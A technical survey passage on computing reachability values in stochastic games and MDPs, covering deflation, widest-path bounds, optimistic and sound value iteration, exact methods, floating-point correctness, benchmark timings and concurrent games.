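The first five models describe network protocols. In "firewire", for example, devices on a shared bus elect a leader, and the question is how likely they are to do so before a deadline. The model "mer" describes the Mars rover's resource arbiter, and the failure rate is the probability that a message between the arbiter and its users gets lost.

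When the iteration covers all states, collapsing is faster than deflation, though seldom by much. Deflation took 3% to 66% longer on the models in the table that both methods finished. It has to process end components repeatedly, while a merged component needs no further processing. So there is little reason to choose deflation for an MDP.

Computing an upper bound often takes little extra time compared with PRISM's explicit engine, which stores every state and transition separately. On the wireless protocol "wlan", deflation was slightly faster. Storm was much faster on the large models, but it also represents models more compactly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Eisentraut and colleagues expect that such a representation would speed up deflation by a similar amount, but they did not build one.

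The simulations do best on firewire. With a deadline of 220, they visited 751 of 10,490,495 states. Raising the deadline to 260 enlarged the model by about half, to 15,255,584 states, but the answer did not depend on more of them, and the simulations visited 596. Each run took 5 seconds, while deflation on the full model took 418 seconds for the smaller model and 894 for the larger.

In other models most states affect the answer, so simulation is a slow way to visit them all. The simulations explored 26,650 of the 36,850 states of csma and 1,213 of the 1,240 states of the game cdmsn. The rover model can be of either kind, depending on its failure rate. At a rate of 0.0001, the simulations needed to explore 2,032 of almost nine million states, but at 0.1 they didn't finish.

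Simulations also fail when runs rarely make progress, as in the hand-built model "hm". Nearly every run there falls back to the start, and the algorithm cuts it off as if an end component had trapped it. Simulation with deflation ran out of time on the model's 41 states, while deflation without simulation took 70 seconds. The program of Brázdil and colleagues, which allows longer runs, finished in 604 seconds. On "leader" its longer runs were a disadvantage. It explored 128,593 states without a result, while the version with shorter runs finished after exploring 22,368.

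### How many rounds do the bounds need?

The chain with the 0.98 loop needed 684 rounds for a precision of one in a million. By the same calculation, a chain with a 0.9999 loop would need about 138,000. *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators* (Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to halting games, in which play reaches a target or a sink with probability 1 whatever the players do.

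If both players fix one action per state, the game becomes a Markov chain. In the long run, the probability that play is still undecided shrinks by a constant factor per round, called the spectral radius of the chain's undecided part. Let γ be the largest such factor over all pairs of strategies. The difference 1 − γ is the spectral gap, which is 0.02 in the chain with the 0.98 loop. For a game with n states, where D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities in any one random step, the result is:

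```
number of rounds = O( n / (1 − γ) · log(2D) )
```

After that many rounds, the estimates are close enough to determine the exact values. The bound holds for any starting estimates between 0 and 1, so it applies to both the upper and lower sequences.

The older analysis used a cruder quantity, the smallest probability with which play ends within n steps. The two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose play starts at the beginning of a line of 20 states. At each step it either stays put or moves on, with probability 1/2 each, and from the last state it moves on to the target. Play reaches the target in 20 steps only if it moves on every time, which has probability 1/2^20, about one in a million. This probability alone shows only that about 290 million rounds are enough for a precision of one in a million.

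Play takes 40 steps on average, and after 100 rounds the gap between the bounds is about 10^(−10). The spectral gap is 1/2 for any length of the line. In general, the new bound is never worse than the old one by more than a constant factor.

The worst case is still exponential, because the spectral gap can be tiny. In the model "hm", each additional lucky step needed in a row roughly doubles the number of rounds. Deflation took 70 seconds on its 41 states but 36 seconds on a version of wlan with 728,990 states. Model size is therefore a poor predictor of how long value iteration will take.

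Games with end components outside the targets and sinks are not halting, so the analysis doesn't apply to them directly. An old construction makes any game halting by giving every action a tiny probability of moving to a sink, but the spectral gap of the new game can be as small as that probability. Eisentraut and colleagues note that recovering the original values requires a probability smaller than standard machine precision even for a game with 27 states.

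With deflation, the number of rounds also depends on how soon the lower bound ranks Minimizer's actions correctly. In the game with the waiting state w, the search switched to the right component in round 5. If the exit from q were worth 0.599999 instead of 0.3, just below the 0.6 of the exit from r, the switch would come in round 61. This delay hardly matters here, since the bounds of w need 62 rounds to come within one millionth of each other. If the two exits differ by less than ε, deflating the wrong component leaves the upper bound too high by less than ε, so the loop may still stop.

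### Is there a fast algorithm for every game?

The exponential running time could be a weakness of value iteration or a property of the problem. Complexity theory studies the yes-or-no version of the problem, which asks whether the value of the initial state is at least a given number p. If the answer is yes, an optimal strategy for Maximizer is a short proof, because fixing it leaves an MDP in which only Minimizer has choices, and linear programming solves that MDP in polynomial time. If the answer is no, an optimal strategy for Minimizer is a short proof for the same reason.

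The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, the classes of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers, respectively, have short proofs. Such a problem can't be NP-complete unless the two classes are equal, which most researchers doubt. This problem is one of the few natural ones in both classes with no known polynomial algorithm. Phalakarn and Hasuo's *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) lists several other kinds of stochastic game that are equally hard, meaning that a polynomial algorithm for one would give a polynomial algorithm for all. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues call the existence of such an algorithm a major open problem.

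For a long time, the best deterministic algorithms needed exponential time in the worst case, while a randomised one ran in subexponential time (Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues, *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*). This changed in October 2026 with the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, which includes quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives their bound as 2^O((log L)²) bit operations, where L is the input length.

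The algorithm takes a game in which every move has a reward and the players care about the long-run average reward, and it finds the states from which this average is at least 0. To test whether V(s) ≥ p in a reachability game, we give the loop at each target a reward of 1 − p and every other move a reward of −p. A play then averages 1 − p if it reaches a target and −p otherwise. The expected average is therefore the probability of reaching a target minus p, which is at least 0 exactly when that probability is at least p. Twenty such tests, each halving the remaining interval, determine V(s) to within one in a million.

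A quasipolynomial bound lies between polynomial and exponential. If the constant in the exponent is 1, an input of 1,000 bits gives about 2^100 operations, or 10^30, compared with 2^1,000 for an exponential algorithm. This is a huge theoretical improvement, but the bound alone does not guarantee that an algorithm is practical for models with millions of states. Value iteration has a far worse bound but solves many such models in minutes.

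*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) takes another approach to simple stochastic games. It concerns maps that bring any two points closer together, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. The Bellman update becomes such a map if each step discounts the future slightly, and solving the discounted game accurately enough gives the exact values of the original game.

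Lu and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for games with a fixed number k of random vertices, where every action with an uncertain outcome counts as one random vertex. The courier game has three. The number of operations doesn't depend on the probabilities, so raising a loop's probability from 0.98 to 0.9999 doesn't increase it. But the exponent of the polynomial grows like 2^k, which is about a million for 20 uncertain actions. For reachability games, they cite an earlier randomised method whose expected time is only 2^O(k) times a polynomial. Neither method suits a protocol model with thousands of uncertain actions.

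### What "guaranteed" means on a computer

The correctness proofs treat L and U as exact real numbers, but programs usually store them as 64-bit floating-point numbers. These keep about 16 decimal digits and can represent only fractions whose denominator is a power of two. For example, the closest such number to 0.3 is about 10^(−17) smaller than 0.3.

In the three-state game, where leaving from q reaches the target with probability 0.3, a program that rounds to the nearest floating-point number therefore returns an upper bound just below the true value, so strictly speaking, the guarantee is false. The error is far too small to matter in practice, but it is useful to know how large it can become.

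Bellman updates can't amplify errors. If every upper bound is at most x too low, then so is every average, maximum or minimum of them. The same holds for deflation, which only copies the bound of an exit. Each round therefore adds at most its own rounding error. If a state has ten successors, this error is roughly 10^(−15), so after a million rounds the upper bound is too low by at most about 10^(−9), a thousandth of the precision in the experiments above. The bound is less reliable after billions of rounds.

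A program can obtain a strict guarantee by rounding up in every calculation of U and down in every calculation of L. It must also replace each probability that it can't store exactly with an upper or lower estimate. The bounds are then always on the correct side of V, but they may no longer meet. In a state with loop probability p, rounding up by e in every round keeps the upper bound about e / (1 − p) above the value. If e = 10^(−16) and play leaves the loop with probability 10^(−10), this gap is about 10^(−6), and the program never stops if the user asks for more precision.

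Another option is to run the previous section's certificate check on the final U in exact arithmetic, which is possible because every floating-point number is an exact fraction. If U passes, it is a valid upper bound regardless of how the first program rounded. A failed check doesn't prove that U is wrong, because the program may only have rounded a last digit down. L has no such check, and its validity still depends on starting at 0 and rounding down.

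## Which other methods give converging upper bounds?

Inside an end component, the states' upper bounds can keep one another too high. Deflation fixes this by lowering the bounds directly. Other methods change the game, change the update, guess a bound and test it, or compute the value without iterating on an upper bound.

### Making every game halt

The oldest method gives every action a small extra probability ε of moving to a sink, so play must end and the simple upper bound converges. Condon published this construction in the early 1990s, and *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail.

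The extra moves also change the values, but rounding can recover the original ones. The construction first splits every random step into fair coin tosses. In a game of this form with n states, every value is a fraction with denominator at most 4^n. If ε is small enough, rounding a new value to the nearest such fraction gives the original value.

To be small enough, ε must at least be below 4^(−n), which is about 5.6 · 10^(−17) for the 27 states mentioned in the previous section. Subtracting an ε this small from 1 in 64-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1, so the upper bound stays stuck. Exact arithmetic wouldn't help much. In an end component where the bounds only copy one another, each round multiplies them by 1 − ε, so they need about 0.69/ε rounds to fall from 1 to 1/2, which is more than 10^16 rounds for 27 states.

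The construction also makes the game larger. On a model with 1,244 states, Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues found that it raised the memory needed from 120 MB to 10.5 GB.

Ordinary value iteration followed by rounding, as described in the first section, does not require changing the game. But it has to run for enough iterations to cover the worst case, so an easy model takes as long as the hardest one of its size.

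### Widest paths

Phalakarn, Takisaka and colleagues introduced a different update in 2020. It gives each action a width equal to its current upper bound, U(s, a), and each path the width of its narrowest action. The new upper bound of a state is the width of the widest path from it to a target. A path that stays in a cycle never reaches a target and has width 0, so the states in a cycle can't keep each other's upper bounds high.

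In the MDP with states s and t, where all bounds start at 1, the moves between s and t have width 1 and the exit c has width 2/3. Every path to the target uses c, so both states get the bound 2/3 in the first round. Deflation and collapsing give the same bound.

The 2020 version handles Minimizer as deflation does. It uses the lower bound L to discard Minimizer's bad actions and then treats the rest as an MDP. Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo (2025), in *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration*, removed the dependence on L by letting both players take part. In their widest path game, the owner of a state picks an action, and Maximizer, instead of chance, picks the successor. The new bounds W are the least solution of:

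```
W(s) = 1                                                            if s is a target
W(s) = max over a of min( U(s, a), highest W(s′) among successors )   if s belongs to Maximizer
W(s) = min over a of min( U(s, a), highest W(s′) among successors )   if s belongs to Minimizer
```

Replacing chance by Maximizer can only help Maximizer, so W never falls below V if U didn't. Taking the least solution matters, because a value then has to start at a target and spread backwards. The following procedure computes it, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths:

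```
WIDEST(U)
    W(s) := 1 for targets, 0 for all other states
    repeat
        among the remaining actions a of states s with W(s) = 0, pick the one with
            the largest x = min( U(s, a), highest W(s′) among successors of a )
        if there is none, or x = 0:  return W
        if s belongs to Minimizer and has another action left:  delete a for this run
        else:  W(s) := x
```

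The procedure takes actions in descending order of x. The first one that comes up for a Maximizer state is therefore its best. A Minimizer state loses its actions one by one until only the narrowest is left. In the three-state game with exits worth 0.3 and 0.6, where the bounds of p, q and r start at 1, a single run gives the exact values:

| Step | Chosen action | x | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r leaves | 0.6 | W(r) := 0.6 |
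| 2 | p moves to r | 0.6 | deleted, since p can still move to q |
| 3 | q leaves | 0.3 | W(q) := 0.3 |
| 4 | p moves to q | 0.3 | W(p) := 0.3 |

Deflation needed two rounds here and used L to find the component {p, q}. The widest path procedure never looks for end components.

### Why the widest path bound converges

The update from U to W is the same continuous operation in every round, so the bounds converge to a function U* that the update leaves unchanged. It remains to show that U* = V, and the proof again looks at the states with the largest gap:

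1. Suppose the largest gap d between U* and V is positive. An average never exceeds the highest successor, so at U* the inner minimum is always just U*(s, a).
2. At a Maximizer state with gap d, take the action that is best in the widest path game. Its U* equals that of the state, and its V is at most that of the state, so the average gap of its successors is at least d. Every successor therefore has gap d.
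3. At a Minimizer state with gap d, take the action that is optimal for reaching the target. Its V equals that of the state, and its U* is at least that of the state, so again every successor has gap d.
4. If both players use these actions, play never leaves the states with gap d. Targets have gap 0, so play never reaches one.
5. But Maximizer plays the widest path game optimally here, and U* is positive at these states. Some path under these very actions must therefore reach a target, which is a contradiction.

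Unlike the proof for deflation, this one never has to find an end component.

Phalakarn and colleagues run the algorithm on a game with six states. Under optimal play, s0 leads to itself, to s1 and to the target with probability 1/3 each, and s1 leads back to s0 with probability 3/4. With probability 1/4, s1 leads to a group of three states where Minimizer can keep play forever. The values of s0 and s1 are 4/5 and 3/5. With the ordinary Bellman update and every bound starting at 1, all the upper bounds would stay there. With widest paths they fall:

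| Round | L(s0) | L(s1) | U(s0) | U(s1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/4 | 11/12 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 61/108 | 1/3 | 8/9 | 11/16 |

Round 1 sets the upper bounds of the three states in the group to 0, because Minimizer can block every path from them to the target. After that, the bounds of s0 and s1 decrease at the same rate as in ordinary value iteration.

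The two-player version is slow per round, because every round has to rank the actions of the whole game. Deleting Minimizer's actions one by one makes this ranking take longer than in the 2020 version, which is therefore sometimes faster overall. The 2020 version is slower when L converges slowly. In a family of games called ECchain, for example, Minimizer chooses between two long chains, one nearly worthless to Maximizer and one nearly certain to reach the target. The values of L for the two chains differ clearly only after about as many rounds as the chain has states, whereas the two-player version deletes Minimizer's worse choice in round 1 and stops.

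### Guessing the bound and checking it

Value iteration from below is usually close to V when it seems to have converged. Optimistic value iteration, which Hartmanns and Kaminski proposed for MDPs in 2020, uses this by guessing an upper bound slightly above L and testing the guess. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* extends it to games:

```
OPTIMISTIC(ε)
    ε′ := ε
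    repeat
        run value iteration on L until no estimate changes by more than ε′
        U(s) := 0 where L(s) = 0,  and L(s) + ε elsewhere (at most 1)
        repeat up to 1/ε′ times
            U′ := one Bellman update of U, followed by deflation
            if U′ ≤ U in every state:  return L and U
            U := the smaller of U and U′ in every state
        ε′ := ε′ / 2
```

The test works because, as the section on correctness proved, any function that the Bellman update B does not increase lies above V.

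The algorithm computes U′ by updating U with deflation, then tests whether U′ ≤ U. This is easier to pass than the plain test B(U) ≤ U, but passing it still shows that U is an upper bound, because U′ then passes the plain test. Outside the deflated components, U′ equals B(U), and B(U′) ≤ B(U) because U′ ≤ U. Inside a deflated component, staying actions and exits are both worth at most the best exit's bound, by the earlier argument about deflation. Hence B(U′) ≤ U′, and V ≤ U′ ≤ U.

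The test does not depend on how the function was found, so a good guess is as useful as a bound computed over thousands of rounds. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* uses this kind of certificate in practice for MDPs. The paper proves its certificates correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and provides a formally verified checker. It also extends Storm to produce the certificates and uses them to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection, which nobody had formally certified before.

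On the slow self-loop chain with ε = 0.01, value iteration first seems to converge at 0.0198. The guess is 0.0298, and the update raises it to 0.0392, so the test rejects the answer that the usual stopping rule would have returned. The guess passes only when it is at least 0.5. If the threshold is halved after each failure, the guess passes on the seventh attempt, in round 207, while the two-sided method takes 228 rounds. The guess saves few rounds here because L still has to come within ε of V.

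The method works best when L converges quickly and the upper bound that starts at 1 does not. The version for MDPs collapsed end components beforehand, which isn't possible in games, so the version for games uses deflation instead. It keeps L fixed during each series of tests, because otherwise the candidates for deflation could change between rounds and the update might no longer preserve order.

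### Guessing strategies instead of values

The same paper also proposes guessing the two players' strategies. It solves the game one strongly connected component at a time, starting nearest the targets and sinks. If the values are approximate, each component inherits the errors of the one after it. In a chain of one-state components that loop or move on with probability 1/2 each, these errors build up. After about 19 components, the interval is slightly wider than the required 10^(−6), and rounding prevents further progress.

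The remedy is to compute approximate bounds for a component, derive a strategy for each player from them, and solve the resulting Markov chain exactly as a system of linear equations. A local test then checks that neither player can gain by changing one action. If the test fails, strategy iteration (explained in the section on exact methods below) solves the component. The strategies passed in more than 99% of the case studies, whereas the first guess of optimistic value iteration passed in only 15% of the randomly generated ones.

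In a game with end components, passing the local test does not by itself prove that the guessed strategy is optimal. For example, the Minimizer state may have a loop and an exit that reaches the target with probability 1/2. If the guessed strategy takes the exit, the resulting chain gives the state a value of 1/2. Looping then also seems to be worth 1/2, so the test passes although the true value is 0. The paper's rule avoids this mistake here because Minimizer follows the lowest estimate, which is 0 for the loop. The result therefore depends on good bounds as well as on the test.

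### Bounds from a geometric series

The interval U − L on the self-loop chain shrinks by only 2% per round, even though the chain does the same thing every time. Sound value iteration, which Quatmann and Katoen introduced for MDPs in 2018, makes use of the repetition. It tracks two numbers for each state: reach_k(s), the probability of reaching a target within k steps, and stay_k(s), the probability of still being undecided after k steps. If every undecided state has a value between l and u, then

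```
reach_k(s) + stay_k(s) · l  ≤  V(s)  ≤  reach_k(s) + stay_k(s) · u
```

Let v be the highest value of any undecided state, and let s be a state that has it. Then v ≤ reach_k(s) + stay_k(s) · v, so v ≤ reach_k(s) / (1 − stay_k(s)). The largest quotient over all undecided states can therefore serve as u, and the smallest as l. In the chain, one step gives reach = 0.01 and stay = 0.98, so the largest and smallest quotients are both 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. This gives the exact answer after one iteration, whereas Azeem and colleagues report 682 iterations for bounded value iteration. They also give a game with three undecided states and a similar loop, on which this method takes 2 iterations instead of 685.

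When players have choices, the quotient can be wrong. Suppose Maximizer can either leave for a value of 0.6 or take the slow loop, which returns to the same state with probability 0.98, reaches the target with probability 0.01 and fails with probability 0.01. With u = 1, the loop looks better, since 0.01 + 0.98 is 0.99. Its quotient is 0.5, but the state is worth 0.6. The algorithm avoids this error by not lowering u past the point where another action becomes better. Here it stops at u ≈ 0.602, where 0.01 + 0.98u equals 0.6. In the next round, the exit looks better and the answer is exact.

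End components cause more trouble than in ordinary value iteration. As long as play can stay inside one forever, stay_k remains 1 and the quotient is undefined. Deflation can't be applied directly because the algorithm combines reach, stay and the global u to get each state's upper bound instead of storing the bound separately. Lowering the bound would require new values for reach and stay, and there may be no choice that is right for the whole component.

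Azeem and colleagues therefore make Maximizer take the exits. One exit per simple end component isn't enough. Suppose x, y and z belong to Maximizer, each can move to the other two, and only x has an exit. If x leaves, y and z can still move back and forth forever, so stay remains 1 for both. {y, z} needs its own exit, a move to x. So the method must work with parts smaller than simple end components, which it finds by the repeated search for best exits described in the section on deflation.

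Even so, the chosen exit can alternate. In one of their examples, two connected Maximizer states, s0 and s1, each have an exit that may loop back, and both states have value 1/2. At first the exit from s0 has the estimate 2/3 and the exit from s1 has 0.6, so s0 uses its exit. In the next round the estimate for s0 is 5/9, so s1 uses its exit and s0 moves to s1, which undoes the progress at s0. To prevent this, a Maximizer state keeps its old numbers for a round if the update would raise its upper bound.

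Azeem and colleagues present the method as a way to understand cycles rather than as a faster tool. One state with poor information worsens the global bounds l and u for every other state, so they propose separate bounds for each strongly connected component.

### Exact methods

Strategy iteration searches through strategies instead of values:

```
choose a strategy for Maximizer that does not stay in an end component forever
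repeat
    compute the value x of every state when Minimizer answers this strategy optimally
    at each Maximizer state, switch to a better action under x, if there is one
until no action changes
```

Suppose the robot starts with the road in the courier game. Then x(h) = 0.6, and the adversary does best by blocking at the gate, so x(g) = 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.7. The corridor is therefore worth 0.7, and the robot switches to it. This raises x to 0.8 at both states. The road still gives only 0.6, so the algorithm stops with the exact answer. Until the last round, x is only a lower bound, because it is the value that one strategy guarantees. At the end, no Bellman update raises x, so it is also an upper bound.

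Strategy iteration has to solve an MDP in every round, and the best known bound on the number of strategies it may have to try is exponential. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues have recently tightened the analysis for reachability with the spectral gap. In practice the result is only as exact as the MDP solver. The version by Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues failed on the hand-built model "hm" because it relied on PRISM's value iteration to solve the Markov chains.

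Condon's quadratic program states the whole game as one optimisation problem. For a halting game where every undecided state has two actions a and b, it is:

```
minimise    Σ ( V(s) − V(s, a) ) · ( V(s) − V(s, b) )   over the undecided states s
subject to  V(s) ≥ V(s, a) and V(s) ≥ V(s, b)           if s belongs to Maximizer
            V(s) ≤ V(s, a) and V(s) ≤ V(s, b)           if s belongs to Minimizer
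            V = 1 at targets,  V = 0 at sinks
```

The two factors in each term have the same sign, so no term is negative. The sum is 0 exactly when every state's value equals the value of one of its actions. Together with the constraints, this condition gives the Bellman equations. In the courier game the sum is (V(h) − 0.6)(V(h) − V(g)) + (V(g) − 0.4 − 0.5V(h))(V(g) − 0.9), which is 0 when both values are 0.8.

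Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues adapted the program to games with end components, removing the need for Condon's ε. For each maximal end component that both players share, they add constraints that cover every pair of strategies inside it. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the size of the component, so the method can handle many small components but not a large one. They also allowed more than two actions per state by multiplying more factors, which makes the program higher-order instead of quadratic.

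Solvers handle convex quadratic programs in polynomial time, but nobody knows whether a convex program of polynomial size exists for these games. In *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra translate stochastic games in polynomial time into semidefinite programs, a related kind of optimisation problem whose unknowns form a matrix. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether semidefinite programs have a solution would therefore also solve stochastic games in polynomial time.

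### Which method is fastest?

Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues compared deflation, strategy iteration and programming on 34 models, with a limit of 15 minutes and a precision of 10^(−6) for the iterative method. The table shows times in seconds for six models where the methods differ or the model is large. Deflation ran every 100 rounds, and "by component" means solving one strongly connected component at a time:

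| Model | States | End components | Deflation | Strategy iteration | Strategy iteration by component | Quadratic program | Higher-order program by component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloud, N = 6 | 34,954 | 2,176 | 2 | under 1 | under 1 | timeout | 21 |
| hallway robot, 10 × 10 | 400,000 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 98 | 11 |
| avoidance robot, 15 × 15 | 480,464 | 6 | timeout | 825 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
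| many small components | 3,002 | 1,000 | 151 | timeout | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| one large component | 20,003 | 1 | 226 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| hm | 61 | 0 | timeout | timeout | timeout | under 1 | wrong result |

Deflation and strategy iteration performed similarly on most models but failed on different ones. Only strategy iteration solved the avoidance game in the table. Only deflation solved the largest game with a single big end component, a pair of long chains without random loops.

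Only the quadratic program gave a correct result on "hm", but lengthening the model's chains by one state made its result wrong too, because the probabilities became too small for the solver's arithmetic. Condon's original program, with its transformation of the game, solved only 3 of the 34 models.

Phalakarn and colleagues compared the newer methods in 2025, with a limit of 10 minutes and the same precision. "PET2" is the tool that combines deflation with collapsing and explores only part of the model. Times are again in seconds:

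| Model | Deflation | PET2 | Optimistic | Sound | Widest paths, 2020 | Widest paths, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoidance robot, 20 × 20, "find" | 551.1 | 68.6 | timeout | 564.3 | 178.5 | 188.0 |
| cloud, N = 6 | timeout | timeout | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| hallway robot, 10 × 10 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 11.9 | timeout | timeout |
| investors, 2 and 40 | 166.6 | 86.4 | 200.2 | 346.5 | 252.8 | 271.3 |
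| mdsm, 5 households | 90.5 | 54.1 | 82.8 | 139.3 | 52.9 | 61.0 |
| BigMec, 10,000 | timeout | 18.7 | 33.0 | timeout | 28.6 | 35.3 |
| manyECs, 10,000 | timeout | 108.6 | timeout | timeout | 30.5 | 30.6 |
| ECchain, 10,000 | timeout | timeout | 64.7 | 393.3 | 48.5 | 22.7 |

The last three models are artificial, and ECchain was designed to show the advantage of the two-player version. The widest path methods do best when there are many end components, as in cloud, manyECs and ECchain. Both versions timed out on the hallway model, which every other method solved in about 10 seconds. PET2 was fastest on many of the case-study models, partly because of engineering that the widest path prototype lacks.

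Few case studies exist, so *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* added randomly generated games to its comparison. No method with guaranteed precision was clearly best, although the 2020 widest path algorithm had the lowest total time. Random games with 10,000 states were hard for every method, while some case studies with more than 100,000 states were easy.

The results for one model can differ more between papers than between methods. On cloud with N = 6, deflation took 123 seconds in the experiments of Eisentraut and colleagues, 2 seconds in the 2022 comparison, and more than 600 seconds in a 2025 paper. Preprocessing is one likely reason. In the 2022 comparison, 2,176 end components remained after a preliminary graph analysis had settled the easy ones, whereas Eisentraut and colleagues counted 17,477 simple end components.

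## What if both players move at once, or the probabilities are unknown?

The methods so far assume that only one player chooses at a time and that all transition probabilities are known. But two robots that meet at a doorway decide at the same moment, and engineers usually have to estimate from data how often a sensor fails. Converging upper bounds exist for both cases, though exits and end components are harder to identify.

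### Simultaneous moves

In each state of a concurrent game, both players choose an action at the same time, and the two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. The turn-based games of the previous sections are the special case where, in each state, one of the players has only one action.

An example in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) contains a state that works as follows:

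| | Minimizer plays c | Minimizer plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer plays a | target | sink |
| Maximizer plays b | sink | target with probability 1/2, otherwise the state repeats |

Maximizer can guarantee nothing by committing to one action, because Minimizer answers a with d and b with c. Suppose Maximizer plays a with probability p in every round. Against c, Maximizer wins with probability p. Against d, the winning probability x satisfies x = (1 − p)(1/2 + x/2), so x = (1 − p)/(1 + p). The first probability rises with p and the second falls, so the best guarantee is where they are equal, which gives p² + 2p − 1 = 0 and p = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Minimizer can hold Maximizer to the same winning probability by playing c with probability √2 − 1 in every round, so √2 − 1 is the value.

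All the probabilities in this game are 0, 1/2 or 1, but its value is irrational. So, unlike in turn-based games, rounding the estimate to the nearest candidate fraction can't give the exact value.

The Bellman update now has to solve a small matrix game in every state, which a linear program can do. The entry for a pair of actions is the average estimate of the successors. If v is the current estimate in the example, the entries are 1 for a and c, (1 + v)/2 for b and d, and 0 otherwise. The value of this matrix is (1 + v)/(3 + v), which becomes the new estimate:

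| Round | L | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.4000 | 0.4286 |
| 3 | 0.4118 | 0.4167 |
| 4 | 0.4138 | 0.4146 |

The simple upper bound converges because every pair of actions may end the game, so the state isn't an end component.

### When Maximizer has no optimal strategy

Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger illustrate the harder case in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025). Maximizer is hiding and wants to get home dry, and Minimizer has a single snowball:

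| | Minimizer throws | Minimizer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer runs | wet | home |
| Maximizer hides | home | the state repeats |

If Maximizer runs with probability ε > 0 in every round, Minimizer does best by throwing in the first round, and Maximizer still gets home with probability 1 − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the value is 1, but no strategy achieves it. If Maximizer ever runs with positive probability, Minimizer can throw in the first round where that happens and has a positive chance of hitting. If Maximizer never runs, Minimizer can wait forever, and Maximizer never gets home.

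In the full version of the game, Maximizer can slip. If Maximizer runs while Minimizer waits, Maximizer gets home, falls and gets wet, or goes back to hiding, with probability 1/3 each, and the value drops to 1/2. Grobelna and colleagues write that here too, Maximizer can only come close to this value, but running with probability 1/10 in every round attains it. If Minimizer throws, Maximizer gets home with probability 0.9. If Minimizer always waits, the probability x of getting home satisfies x = 0.1 · (1/3 + x/3) + 0.9x, so x = 1/2.

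The upper bound gets stuck at 1 in both versions. When U = 1, hiding has value 1 whatever Minimizer does, so the update returns 1 again.

### Why simple end components don't carry over

In turn-based games, deflation starts from Maximizer's exits, the actions that may leave the component. All other actions always stay in it. In the concurrent snowball game, hiding leaves the state if Minimizer throws and stays if Minimizer waits, so it is neither an exit nor a staying action.

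Treating strategies, rather than actions, as exits doesn't solve the problem. Any strategy that runs with positive probability is an exit, because it may leave the state whatever Minimizer does. Without slipping, these strategies get better as that probability shrinks, but in the limit Maximizer hides forever and never gets home. So there is no best exit, which the definition of a simple end component requires.

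Two earlier stopping criteria failed at this point. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger published the first in 2009 and later found an irreparable mistake in it. The algorithm can lower an upper bound below the true value. In their counterexample, a state has the value 0.6, but its upper bound falls to 2 − √2, about 0.586.

The 2019 paper makes the opposite error, giving bounds that are valid but may not converge. It considers strategies that have some chance of leaving the component whatever Minimizer does, and excludes only actions that are certain to stay. Hiding is not certain to stay, so the paper allows a strategy that runs with probability ε and otherwise hides. With slipping and U = 1, this strategy seems to be worth 1 − ε if Minimizer throws and 1 − ε/3 if Minimizer waits. The supremum over all ε is 1, so deflation leaves the bound at 1. Grobelna and colleagues show the same failure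 on a three-state game.

### Deflating layer by layer

Their remedy asks how play really leaves the component when Maximizer hides almost all the time. Minimizer's best reply is to wait, so play leaves only when Maximizer runs while Minimizer waits. In general, the algorithm finds the exit value of a state as follows:

1. Find Maximizer's hazardous strategies. These are optimal under the current U and better than every strategy that is sure to have a chance of leaving, but Minimizer has a reply that keeps play in the component. In the snowball game, the hazardous strategy is always to hide.
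2. Find Minimizer's trapping strategies, which are optimal replies that keep play inside against every hazardous strategy. Here, this is waiting.
3. Keep only the columns of the matrix that trapping strategies use, and the rows that may leave against them and that no hazardous strategy uses. Here, one entry remains, for running while Minimizer waits.
4. The value of this smaller matrix is the exit value, or 0 if no rows are left.

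With slipping, the remaining entry is 1/3 + U/3. The upper bound falls from 1 to 2/3, then 5/9, then 14/27, and converges to 1/2. This is the same sequence as in the MDP with states s and t.

An end component is bloated under U if every one of its states has a hazardous strategy. As in turn-based games, lowering all its bounds to the highest exit value is correct but may not be enough. The algorithm therefore removes the states with the best exit and repeats the procedure on what is left:

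```
DEFLATE(U, C)
    for every maximal bloated end component X inside C:
        b := highest exit value of the states in X
        for every s in X:   U(s) := min( U(s), b )
        remove from X the states whose exit value is b
        for every maximal end component T of the rest:   DEFLATE(U, T)
```

The three-state example shows the layers. All bounds start at 1:

| Round | Component | Best exit | U(s0) | U(s1) | U(s2) |
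|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {s0, s1, s2} | 0.9, from s2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | {s0, s1} | 0.7, from s1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | {s0} | 0.2, from s0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
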